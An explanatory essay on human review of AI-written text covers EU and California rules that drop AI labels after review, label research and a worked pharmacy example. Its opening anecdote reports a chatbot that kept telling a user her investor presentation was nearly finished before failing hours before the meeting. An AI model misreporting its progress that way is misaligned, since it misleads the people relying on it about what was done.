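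One person interviewed for *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) had relied on a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself but kept using chatbots because they had helped her with much more important things, including leaving a religious cult.

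Her decision may be rational, since one bad failure doesn't outweigh many larger benefits. But a well-calibrated user would also become more careful about the kind of task that went wrong, perhaps by asking to see the slides a day earlier. Neither interviews nor a single question about trust can show how often people do this. Jones and colleagues' experiments suggest that people often won't do it without outside feedback. A public report of a failure provides only crude feedback, since it shows that the tool can fail but not how often.

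Human review can also direct blame away from the tool. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) examined how people reacted when an expert, in some cases supported by AI, failed. Among the 219 participants who judged an expert supported by AI, failure lowered trust in the expert on all three measures but had no detectable effect on trust in the AI. The researchers did not test whether the two effects differed, so the AI may have lost some trust too.

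If the pattern holds for the pharmacy, a specialist who approves a wrong answer could take most of the blame for the AI's mistake. Customers might then switch to a competitor with a better-known specialist and ask the same question to a chatbot that runs on the same model.

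## Laws that drop the AI label once a person has reviewed the text

A specialist's approval can also determine whether customers are told that an AI wrote the answer. The EU and California both require labels on some AI-generated text but waive the requirement once a person has reviewed it.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act has required organisations to disclose when text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest was generated or altered by AI. The disclosure isn't required if the text has had human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. California's AB 3030, in force since 1 January 2025, requires a disclaimer on AI-generated messages about a patient's health unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed them.

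### Text that needs a label in the EU

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, explain how the Commission reads the article. They are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it could require a lighter or stricter check than the Commission does.

Text counts as published if a fairly large, open-ended group of unrelated people can read it, whether or not they pay. Matters of public interest include politics, public health, consumer safety and science. Unless the exception applies, the rule requires a label on an AI summary of a newspaper's report on a town council decision and on an AI-altered article about diets and disease on a lifestyle website. The rule doesn't cover fantasy novels, a consultant's advice to a client or a news summary that a chatbot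 gives to one user.

By this reading, the pharmacy would have to label its AI's answer about painkillers, or properly review it, before posting it on a public page. Article 50(4) would not apply if a chatbot gave the answer privately to one visitor, but another part of Article 50 requires chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a page of questions and answers, explains that this helps people "calibrate their trust in the content".

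Breaking these rules can cost an organisation up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

### What counts as review

A publisher can meet the review condition through either human review or editorial control. Under the European Commission's definition, human review means that people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examine the substance of the text, and at least check its facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor actually uses the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, including whether its facts are accurate and its sources reliable. Correcting the grammar, having an editorial policy, running an automated check or giving cursory approval isn't enough.

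Someone must also hold ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including the review. The publisher should disclose who that is, whether a person, an organisation or a post, and how to contact them. These details should be easy to find, for instance in a website's terms and conditions. That example is odd because the same guidelines reject terms of use as a place for the AI label, on the grounds that users often don't read them.

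The exception no longer applies if an AI substantively changes the text after a person approves it. If an editor approves a long article and an AI then cuts it to three bullet points for the newspaper's app, someone would have to check the bullet points too, or the newspaper would have to label them. That seems right, since a summary of a correct article can still contain mistakes.

The table sets out the Commission's examples.

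| AI-generated or AI-altered text | Who checked it | Label needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper article, or a summary of one | Editor-in-chief, with the publisher responsible | No |
| Academic blog | Internal peer reviewers, with the research centre responsible | No |
| Public safety warning | A public official, with the agency responsible | No |
| Listed company's sustainability report | Professionals such as compliance staff | No |
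| Translation of a human-written article | A human reviewer | No |
| Articles on EU policy | Nobody | Yes |
| Articles that another AI reviewed and edited | A human editor, for grammar only | Yes |
| Self-published book on climate change | Nobody competent | Yes |

Text that has had only weak review could still be exempt from the label. The Commission does not say how closely the official must read a safety warning, and in an emergency there may be little time to read it. Media companies may also rely on their existing editorial procedures, which surely vary in quality. An editor-in-chief can't personally read everything a large newspaper publishes, and the guidelines do not specify how much of the checking can be light before the review counts as "cursory".

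A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, gives organisations a recognised way to show that they comply. Organisations that sign the part on labelling commit to having policies for review or editorial control before publication, and to having someone hold editorial responsibility, according to Munch (2026) in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. About 190 organisations, including the Lithuanian news sites 15min and Delfi, had signed the code by the end of July (European Commission, 2026). Supervisors will focus on whether signatories follow the code, while other organisations must find another way to show that they comply.

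### California's undefined review

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) covers health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. Letters and emails must start with a disclaimer, and online chats must display one throughout. The message must also explain how to contact a person. The law does not cover messages about appointments or billing, and its list of covered organisations does not include pharmacies.

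None of this applies if the message was "read and reviewed by a human licensed or certified health care provider". The law defines "clinic" and "artificial intelligence" but not "read" or "reviewed". It does not specify how thorough the review must be, and it does not mention checking facts, consulting the patient's record or documenting the review. The reviewer need not be the patient's own doctor or work in the relevant specialty.

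A doctor who reads a whole draft and sends it without opening the patient's medication list appears to qualify for the exemption from labeling. Legislators presumably meant "reviewed" to require more than "read", so a court or the state's medical board could demand more, but the law doesn't specify how much.

| | EU, Article 50(4) | California, AB 3030 |
|---|---|---|
| Text covered | Published text on matters of public interest | Messages about a patient's health |
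| Who reviews | People with relevant knowledge, or a responsible editor | Any licensed or certified provider |
| Minimum check | The facts, according to the guidelines | None stated |
| Publicly identified responsible party | Expected by the guidelines | Not required |
| AI changes after review | End the exception if substantive | Not mentioned |

In April 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a version of the bill that would have required reviewed messages to state that AI had generated them and a human had reviewed them. Its *AB 3030 (Calderon)* (2024) explained that disclosure would let patients apply "an appropriate degree of skepticism". The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024), as amended on 27 June, replaced the labeling requirement for reviewed messages with the exemption.

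*California Passes Law Regulating Generative AI Use in Healthcare* (Metnick, Spinelli and Watson, 2024) reports that several medical associations supported the exemption because they feared providers would otherwise be put off using AI to save time. Yet in *AB 3030 (Calderon)*, a letter from the state's hospital and medical associations, lobbyists Farouk and Soares (2024) acknowledged that patients want to know whether messages "really came from" their providers or from AI. Under the exemption, patients need not be told this about any message a provider has reviewed.

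### What a missing label tells a reader

Slaughter and May (2026), a law firm, writes that the EU's marking and labelling rules should "in theory" help people understand which content involved AI. But readers can't tell from a missing visible label whether AI was involved in a text. The label may be missing because a person wrote the text, because a person reviewed what an AI wrote, because the rule doesn't cover the text, or because the publisher is breaking the law.

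The rule does not apply to all AI-generated text. The AI Act does not cover someone who uses AI for a personal, unpaid blog. Publishers don't have to label AI text they published before 2 August 2026, but they must label text that was generated before that date and published after it. A police force can issue an AI-generated warning about a terrorist threat without reviewing or labelling it if the law authorises the force to use AI in this way.

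Suppose that people wrote 600 of 1,000 online articles and AI wrote 400. Of the AI articles, 250 need no label because a person reviewed them, 60 fall outside the rule, 60 carry the required label, and 30 should carry it but don't. That leaves 940 unlabeled articles, 36% of which were written by AI. Since AI wrote 40% of all the articles, a reader can infer almost nothing about who wrote an article from its lack of a label.

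A missing label is better evidence that the article is not unreviewed AI text, whose share falls from 15% to just under 10%. Whether that makes the article more reliable depends on the reviewers. Suppose 5% of the human-written articles contain a serious error, and 40% of the AI-written articles did before review.

| Why the article has no label | Articles | With an error, if reviewers catch 90% | With an error, if reviewers catch 25% |
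|---|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 600 | 30 | 30 |
| AI wrote it and a person reviewed it | 250 | 10 | 75 |
| AI wrote it, outside the rule | 60 | 24 | 24 |
| AI wrote it, in breach of the rule | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 940 | 76 (8%) | 141 (15%) |

In both cases, readers would be right to trust unlabelled articles more than labelled ones, 40% of which contain an error. But if reviewers catch only 25% of errors, 30% of the reviewed AI articles still contain one, compared with 5% of the human articles, and readers can't tell the two apart. If the reviewers are good, the reviewed AI articles are slightly more accurate than the human ones, so the missing label doesn't mislead readers about their quality.

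Patients in California learn even less, because the disclaimer never appears if a clinician reads every AI draft before sending it. If AI drafted 30% of such a clinic's messages, there is still a 30% chance that AI drafted a message with no disclaimer. Patients may instead assume that a human wrote it, as the Duke survey suggested.

### Why unmarked items can seem more accurate

Labelling some items can change how people judge the unlabelled ones. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied this with warnings on false news headlines. People who see a headline without a warning may conclude that fact-checkers checked it and found it true, even if nobody has.

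This can be a reasonable inference. Suppose a reader thinks that a share *p* of headlines is true, and that fact-checkers find and mark a share *q* of the false ones without ever marking a true one. The chance that an unmarked headline is true is then

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*))

If half of all headlines are true and checkers mark 20% of the false ones, an unmarked headline has a 56% chance of being true. A reader who believes that checkers mark 75% of the false ones will put the chance at 80%. This reader overestimates the checkers, and people could overestimate doctors or editors in the same way.

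In the first experiment, in July and August 2017, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. For some participants, half the false headlines carried the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the average score of the marked headlines from 0.220 to 0.187. The average score of unmarked headlines rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for false ones and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. The changes were small, perhaps because many people overlooked the warning.

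In the second experiment, in 2019, Pennycook and colleagues told 1,568 people that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines, and asked which ones they would consider sharing. One group saw no stamps, another saw a red "FALSE" stamp on most of the false headlines, and a third also saw a "TRUE" stamp on most of the true ones.

| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
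|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped "FALSE" | | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped "TRUE" | | | 46.0% |

Using only "FALSE" stamps made people more willing to share unstamped false headlines. Adding "TRUE" stamps slightly reversed this effect. With only "FALSE" stamps, 38% of people believed that unstamped headlines had passed a check, compared with 16% when both stamps were used, which supports the explanation that people took a missing stamp as a sign of verification. However, adding "TRUE" stamps also made people less willing to share unstamped true headlines.

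Stamping false headlines could therefore increase the spread of false news overall if most of it goes unstamped. In this experiment, a stamp reduced willingness to share by 13.7 percentage points, while a missing stamp raised it by 6.4 points. If those effects stayed constant, fact-checkers would have to stamp about 32% of false headlines to keep the average willingness to share them from rising.

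An AI label is a much weaker signal than a "FALSE" stamp because it describes a text's origin, not its accuracy. In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, the AI label lowered ratings by less than three points. In Pennycook and colleagues' experiments, the effect on unmarked headlines was roughly a third the size of the effect on marked ones. If the same ratio held for AI labels, unlabelled text would gain less than one point. The effect may be even smaller where labels are rare, because readers who never see a label have no reason to notice that one is missing.

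The two jurisdictions also differ in whether people can compare labelled and unlabelled text. EU readers will see some labelled articles alongside unlabelled ones, as the participants did. A patient whose clinic reviews every draft won't see any labels, so the more likely problem there is that the patient will assume the doctor wrote any message sent from the doctor's account.

### Whether review should replace the label

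The best argument for the exemptions is that they encourage review. If checking AI text removes a label that lowers readers' trust, more publishers will check it. But they also have an incentive to choose the cheapest check that qualifies, so the minimum standard matters a lot. In the EU, a qualifying check would probably have to cover the facts if courts follow the guidelines, while in California a quick read may be enough.

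Exemptions also avoid labels that are of little use to readers. If a competent translator has checked an AI translation line by line, a label may make readers doubt an accurate article. And if most newspapers use AI for something, labels on nearly every article would not help readers identify unchecked text. An EU label that appears only on unreviewed text is at least a fairly clear warning.

Supporters can also argue that a responsible person helps an injured reader more than a label does. The EU approach gives readers someone to complain to. In California, the medical board can act against a doctor who breaks the disclaimer rule, but AB 3030 creates no separate penalty for a careless review that meets its wording. Responsibility can also fall on the reviewer instead of the organisation that chose the AI. Another bill, AB 2575, would have stopped developers and users of clinical decision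 software from escaping liability by arguing that a health worker should have overridden it (CalMatters, 2026). The governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026.

Metnick and colleagues report concerns that California's exemption could give patients a false sense of security, and they urge providers not to approve drafts without properly checking them. The objection is serious because doctors in a simulation missed most of the errors that researchers had planted in AI-drafted messages. Neither law requires anyone to measure what share of errors reviewers catch. Even the EU's stricter standard concerns what reviewers do, so an editor who checks every fact but misses the important error still meets it.

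The case against dropping the label is stronger for medicine than for news. A newspaper reader can often compare several reports, and a mistake about a council meeting seldom injures anyone. A patient usually has only one message about their treatment and little ability to spot an error in it. Patients may also care whether the doctor wrote the message, even if the advice is right. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024) quotes the bill's author as worrying that patients "struggle to understand who they are communicating with". That concern also applies to AI drafts that a person has reviewed.

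California's abandoned double label would have addressed that concern while still disclosing the doctor's review. It might have reduced trust somewhat, as disclosures of AI use in news tend to do, and like Duke's wording, it would not have shown how carefully the doctor had checked the text.

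## Designing what users are told about review and errors

A label can show which parts of an answer a specialist checked, but not how carefully. A pharmacy could replace "reviewed by a specialist" with "A pharmacist checked the doses on 3 November. Nobody checked for interactions with other medicines." A visitor who takes blood pressure tablets would then know to ask about interactions.

The evidence for these design choices is uneven. This section calls a choice "tested" if an experiment varied the feature and recorded how people responded, and "inferred" if the case for it rests on reasoning or on a result from a related problem.

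### Why a general warning does little

A general warning that AI can make mistakes is the easiest thing to tell users, but such warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects in Blanchard and colleagues' review of research on how people handle false AI answers. The review focused on advisers that carry an organisation's name, such as an airline's chatbot, but studies of these in real use are rare, so most of its evidence comes from search tools, quizzes and simulated advice. Kıyak and colleagues, for instance, found that the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Spearing and colleagues made people more sceptical of AI as a source, but did not measurably reduce the influence of particular pieces of AI-written misinformation.

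According to Blanchard and colleagues, a warning works only if users suspect that an answer could be wrong, check it successfully, and then act on what they find. A general warning helps at most with the first of these steps. It doesn't give users a reason to doubt one answer more than another, or a quicker way to check them.

Specific warnings look more promising than general ones. Cabrera and colleagues told people where an AI tended to fail, which helped them detect its errors and rely on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. Bo and colleagues tested three other interventions on 400 people: a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied its answer. Each reduced overreliance in some settings, but people generally got no better at telling good advice from bad. So, if it is true, "this assistant often gets children's doses wrong" should help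 the pharmacy's visitors more than "AI can make mistakes".

A disclaimer may not protect the company much either. Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading answer, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

### What to put on a review label

| Detail | Example | Evidence |
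|---|---|---|
| Who checked | "A pharmacist" | Tested for trust and reliance, rarely with wrong answers |
| What they checked | "The doses" | Inferred |
| When | "3 November 2026" | Inferred |
| What nobody checked | "Interactions with other medicines" | Inferred from tests of specific warnings |
| Status of each answer | "Checked" or "Not checked" | Partly tested, with ratings made by AI |
| Errors that remain | "About 3 in 100 checked answers" | Inferred from tests of accuracy figures |

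The line saying what nobody checked probably matters most, because without it visitors can assume that the check covered everything. It is also the line a marketing department would most want to remove. Publishers that rely on the EU's exemption from labelling should find the other details easy to supply, since the Commission already expects a competent person to have checked the facts.

Labeling each answer as checked or unchecked can show visitors where errors are more likely, which a website-wide badge reading "our pharmacists review answers" can't. Suppose a pharmacist has checked 60 of a website's 100 answers, and 2% of those are still wrong, compared with 10% of the 40 unchecked answers. The website then has 5.2 wrong answers on average. A visitor who uses the labels to double-check only the unchecked answers covers 4 of those 5.2 errors.

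Unchecked answers need their own label. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people in Germany and Austria pictures of invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Some products had a traffic-light label showing low, intermediate or high trustworthiness, and others had no label. Trust, acceptance and intention to use rose with the level shown. People rated unlabelled products about the same as those with the intermediate label.

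Pfeuffer regards assuming that unlabelled products are average as a bias, and argues for compulsory labels. The assumption is reasonable if unlabelled products really are average. But when labels are voluntary, the makers of poor products have the most reason to leave them off, so people who make this assumption will rate those products too highly. Users could likewise overrate an unmarked answer on a page where most answers are marked.

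The experiment doesn't show that the lights improved calibration. Pfeuffer assigned them at random to fictional products, so nobody could be right or wrong about the products, and participants only gave ratings. Participants knew that the light summed up seven EU criteria for trustworthy AI, but not how strict the thresholds were, and it still changed their ratings a great deal. That is a reason to be wary of a single badge for a whole product.

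The best evidence for marking individual items comes from doctors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) had 72 physicians assess six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. They planted serious errors in three of the six. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. Reviewers who did not know the physicians' groups scored the second group's reasoning 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

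That is a useful gain, but the physicians saw the benchmark figure and the lights together, so either could have produced the gain. The lights also came from other models, not from a person who had checked the case. If all three models shared ChatGPT's mistake, the physician would see a green light on a wrong recommendation, and that could easily be worse than seeing no light.

### Whether to publish a catch rate

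If the value of a review depends on the share of errors the reviewer catches, it seems natural to print that share on the label. People respond to such figures, so an inflated one can raise reliance just as an honest one can. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people followed an AI more when researchers implied that it was highly accurate and less when they implied that it wasn't, although its real accuracy never changed.

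Honest figures can help people choose between tools. In a simulated market built by Erlei and colleagues, showing each system's accuracy improved participants' choices enough to offset doubling the number of bad systems. The figures were deliberately imperfect because a third of the bad systems scored as well as the good ones in testing but failed in use. A pharmacy's figure could have the same weakness if the pharmacy tested its specialist only on glaring errors.

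Most visitors need to know what share of answers are still wrong after review, rather than the catch rate. Suppose one website's AI gets 10% of answers wrong and its reviewer catches 70% of the errors, so 3% of answers are still wrong. Another website's AI gets 1% wrong and its reviewer catches only 25% of the errors, which leaves 0.75%. The second website's answers are wrong a quarter as often, but a visitor who compared catch rates would pick the first. The pharmacy can estimate the share still wrong by having a second pharmacist recheck a random sample of reviewed answers. The catch rate is more useful to managers and inspectors, who want to know whether the review is worth its cost.

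Either number needs a decent sample. If a specialist catches 12 of 40 planted errors, the best estimate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 45%. If publication is voluntary, the organisations with the worst figures won't publish them. Pfeuffer's results suggest that users might then rate those organisations as average.

### Evidence beside the answer

Users who can check an answer themselves depend less on whoever reviewed it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of helping people check. They gave 162 Americans 15 AI-extracted facts from news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers made about 30% of the facts wrong by having a language model write plausible false versions, which they matched to the true ones in format and detail.

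One group could open the full article, a second saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third saw an explanation from a language model. The estimates in the two rows below follow from the reported accuracy and acceptance rates if exactly 30% of each group's answers were wrong.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
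| Correct judgements | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Right answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (estimate) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (of 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but the kinds of mistakes they made differed greatly. People shown the AI explanation accepted nearly every answer. They accepted right answers more often than wrong ones by 39 percentage points, compared with about 65 points for people shown the article or the paragraphs. The explanation group missed the most errors and also had the highest trust.

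The third condition closely resembles nominal review. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer, right or wrong. It sometimes disputed the answer anyway, but participants who believed they were getting an independent check mostly got a defence. A model instructed to look for faults might do better, and Irons and colleagues suggest trying explanations that argue both for and against the answer.

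Participants who saw the paragraphs rejected more right answers than those who saw the full article, perhaps because the paragraphs didn't contain enough to confirm them. In an exploratory analysis, the type of support made no detectable difference to accuracy on simple facts such as a location, although people accepted more of these answers with the AI explanation than with the paragraphs. On lists and summaries, people were less accurate with the AI explanation than with the full article. For the pharmacy, these results favour showing the relevant sentence of the official leaflet beside a dose, and linking to the whole leaflet when an answer draws on several parts of it. The participants were members of the public with little at stake, so professional checkers may behave differently.

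Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, studied why explanations can backfire. In March 2025, 200 people judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000, saw an AI's verdict and gave a final answer. The researchers had altered the AI's inputs so that half its verdicts were wrong. About half the participants also saw which features of the car had driven the verdict. On average, participants changed 1.0 right answers to wrong ones and 0.6 wrong answers to right ones, so consulting this AI made their answers slightly less accurate.

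In the statistical model, people who found the AI more transparent made fewer wrong switches than others with similar levels of trust (a coefficient of −0.26). But people who found it more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with more wrong switches (+0.43 together). The net association between perceived transparency and wrong switches was +0.17.

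The study gives a believable account of how an explanation could mislead people, but it does not establish that these explanations did. The researchers randomised only the explanations, while participants reported transparency, trust and responsibility in a questionnaire after the task. The direct correlation between seeing explanations and making wrong switches was 0.105, which could be due to chance in a sample of 200.

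Explanations can help people who are able to follow them. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a trade report, describes an experiment with 101 American radiologists in which step-by-step reasoning improved diagnoses the most, while a list of possible diagnoses raised the risk of following wrong advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than solving the problem alone. Unlike a radiologist, who can compare each step with the scan, a visitor who reads three paragraphs of pharmacology has nothing to check them against.

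### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Designers can also prompt users to think before they accept an AI's answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes prompts that slow people down, for example by asking why a suggestion might be wrong or by having them commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared three such designs with ordinary explanations in a nutrition task with 199 people. The designs reduced overreliance, but people tended to find the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome. *AI Watchdog*, however, reports that three such prompts failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

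In the last of three experiments by Kokje and colleagues, 86 people judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right on 92.5% of pairs. The AI's answer appeared either alongside the photographs or after participants had given their own. In the second version, they saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs, and could then change their answer.

Judging from the reported figures, participants whose first answer the AI contradicted gave it up about 59% of the time when it was wrong and about 16% of the time when it was right, so they were fairly good at telling when to change. But final accuracy was 93.2% when participants answered first and 92.3% when they saw the AI's verdict from the start, a difference within chance. One reason the difference was small is that participants who made the same mistake as the AI never saw a contradiction. When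 the AI was wrong, participants ended up agreeing with it in about 38% of cases if they had answered first and about 28% if they had seen its verdict immediately.

That comparison is fragile because it rests on only three wrong verdicts per person in each version, but it still shows a real design problem. Participants knew that they would see the AI only when it disagreed, so they could take silence as confirmation, much as readers can take a missing warning as a sign that someone has checked a headline. Kokje and colleagues conclude from all three experiments that delaying advice can reduce overreliance but also lead people to reject more correct advice.

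Asking the pharmacy's website visitors to commit to an answer before they see the AI's makes little sense, because most of them came without one. The step better suits pharmacists who review the AI's drafts, because a pharmacist who notes the correct dose before opening the draft can't approve it without thought, and comparing the two takes seconds. This recommendation is inferred, since these experiments did not test pharmacists who review drafts.

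### What an error notice should contain

After an error, the pharmacy might publish a notice like this:

> From 3 to 9 November, some answers on this site failed to warn that ibuprofen can interact with ramipril. The AI was using an outdated leaflet, which we replaced on 9 November. A pharmacist then checked 40 new answers about these medicines and found no errors. If you asked about either medicine that week, please speak to a pharmacist. You can report a mistake with the button under any answer. A pharmacist reads every report within two days.

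The dates and the names of the medicines let visitors work out whether the error concerns them. Cabrera and colleagues' tests of specific warnings give this part some indirect support, but the rest is mostly inferred. Someone who acted on a wrong answer may never return to the website, so the pharmacy should also contact affected visitors directly where it can.

The notice names the outdated leaflet so that visitors know which other answers to doubt. They couldn't work this out from "a technical issue". If the pharmacy doesn't know the cause, it should say so. If the fault lies in the underlying language model, the pharmacy should name the model, since other websites may use it too.

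Users should be told that a problem is fixed only after someone has tested the fix. The test should include reworded versions of the original question, and some unrelated questions to check that the change hasn't broken anything else. Even then, 40 answers without an error are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%, so giving the number of answers tested is more honest than calling the problem solved.

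The report button should come with an explanation of what happens after a user submits a report. People are more willing to use a forecasting tool when they can adjust it even slightly, so a button whose reports nobody acts on could reassure users without making any answer safer. The explanation should also not suggest that the AI learns from each report, unless it does.

### Testing a label with planted errors

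The pharmacy can test whether a label helps before putting it on the website. It takes questions with answers its pharmacists have verified, and writes a wrong version of each answer that matches the right one in length and tone. It then recruits volunteers, randomly assigns each of them to see one of the labels or no label, and asks what they would do after reading each answer, such as take the tablets, read the leaflet or ring a pharmacist. Both versions of every answer should appear in every group. The volunteers get the correct answers at the end, and the wrong answers are kept off the live website.

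Researchers have used this approach in medicine for some time. *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), a registered trial, compares doctors who receive AI recommendations containing deliberate errors with doctors whose recommendations contain none. Choosing the share of errors involves a compromise. Kokje and colleagues used a realistic 7.5% but had too few wrong verdicts to measure some effects. Matschak and colleagues used 50%, which may have made participants unusually aware that the AI was fallible.

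Suppose the pharmacy tests three labels and records 100 decisions about right answers and 100 about wrong ones under each. These results are invented.

| Label | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | All answers accepted (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" | 70 | 40 | 30 points | 110 |
| "Reviewed by a specialist" | 85 | 58 | 27 points | 143 |
| "Specialist checked the doses only" | 84 | 41 | 43 points | 125 |

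"Reviewed by a specialist" is the worst of the three labels when judged by the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. People accepted 18 more mistakes under it than under "AI-generated". A manager who asked people how much they trusted the website would probably still choose it, since people accepted the most answers under it and an average over all answers counts accepted mistakes as successes. Under the doses-only label, people accepted almost as many right answers as under the specialist label (84 against 85) and were nearly as wary of wrong ones as under "AI-generated".

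The gap is calculated as if right and wrong answers were equally common, which they won't be on the live website. If 40 of every 1,000 answers are wrong, the doses-only label would lead visitors to reject about 10 more right answers and accept about 7 fewer wrong ones than the label "reviewed by a specialist" would. The doses-only label is the better choice if accepting a wrong answer is at least 1.4 times as harmful as rejecting a right one, a condition that advice about medicines easily meets.

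A test of this size would be too small to show which label works better. The doses-only label does 13 points better than "AI-generated" on the gap, but with 100 decisions in each cell the margin of error is about 18 points either way. The pharmacy would need roughly 400 right and 400 wrong answers per label for a good chance of detecting a true difference of 13 points, and more if each volunteer judges several answers.

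It should also examine each kind of error separately. A label about doses ought to make people more careful about interactions, but it could make them careless about doses. If most of the 41 accepted errors were wrong doses, the label would be safe only if the specialist actually catches wrong doses. The planted errors should therefore resemble the ones the specialist misses, because those are the errors visitors will see.

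Some volunteers will accept an answer only because they already believed it. The pharmacy can account for this by recording volunteers' own answers before they see the AI's, or by adding a group that has no AI. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses such a group to estimate the influence of right and wrong advice when no first answers were recorded. The group would also let the pharmacy measure how well visitors do without its AI.

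### Reading time, reviewers' time and labels that go out of date

Better information takes longer to read. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, checking against the full article took about 20 seconds more per answer than reading the AI's explanation, or five minutes over 15 answers. Some visitors won't spend that time. Hiding the details behind a click saves space but means fewer people read them. In another experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 77 people could call up an extra rating of how similar two faces were, but they did so for only 12.6% of pairs. The pharmacy should keep the most important limit, such as "interactions not checked", in the visible part of the label and put the reviewer's name and the date behind the click.

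Specialists' time is a harder constraint. If the pharmacy publishes 500 new answers a day and a full check takes three minutes, it needs 25 hours of a pharmacist's time, which is more than three people's working day. Checking only the doses might take 45 seconds per answer, or a little over six hours in total. One person could do that properly but would have to skim if asked for 500 full checks. A label that truthfully claims only a dose check may therefore protect visitors better than one that claims a full check staff don't have time to do. Filling in the label at 20 seconds per answer adds almost three hours a day. Software can record the reviewer's name, the date and the version of the text automatically, so that the pharmacist enters only what they checked.

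A label also goes out of date if someone changes an answer, even just to shorten it, after the pharmacist has approved it. It is safest to attach each approval to one exact version, so that any edit returns the answer to "not checked" until a pharmacist has looked at the change. Because fixing a typo would then trigger a needless review, the pharmacy could reasonably exempt spelling corrections, but not changes to numbers, since a misplaced decimal point can look like a typo.

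An approved answer can become wrong without any edit when a regulator issues a new safety warning. A date on the label helps only visitors who have heard of the warning, so the pharmacy also needs a list of which answers mention which medicines, and someone to withdraw the affected ones. If a chatbot writes a new reply for every visitor, nobody has reviewed that reply before it appears, so it should carry the words "not checked", even if a pharmacist has approved many similar ones.
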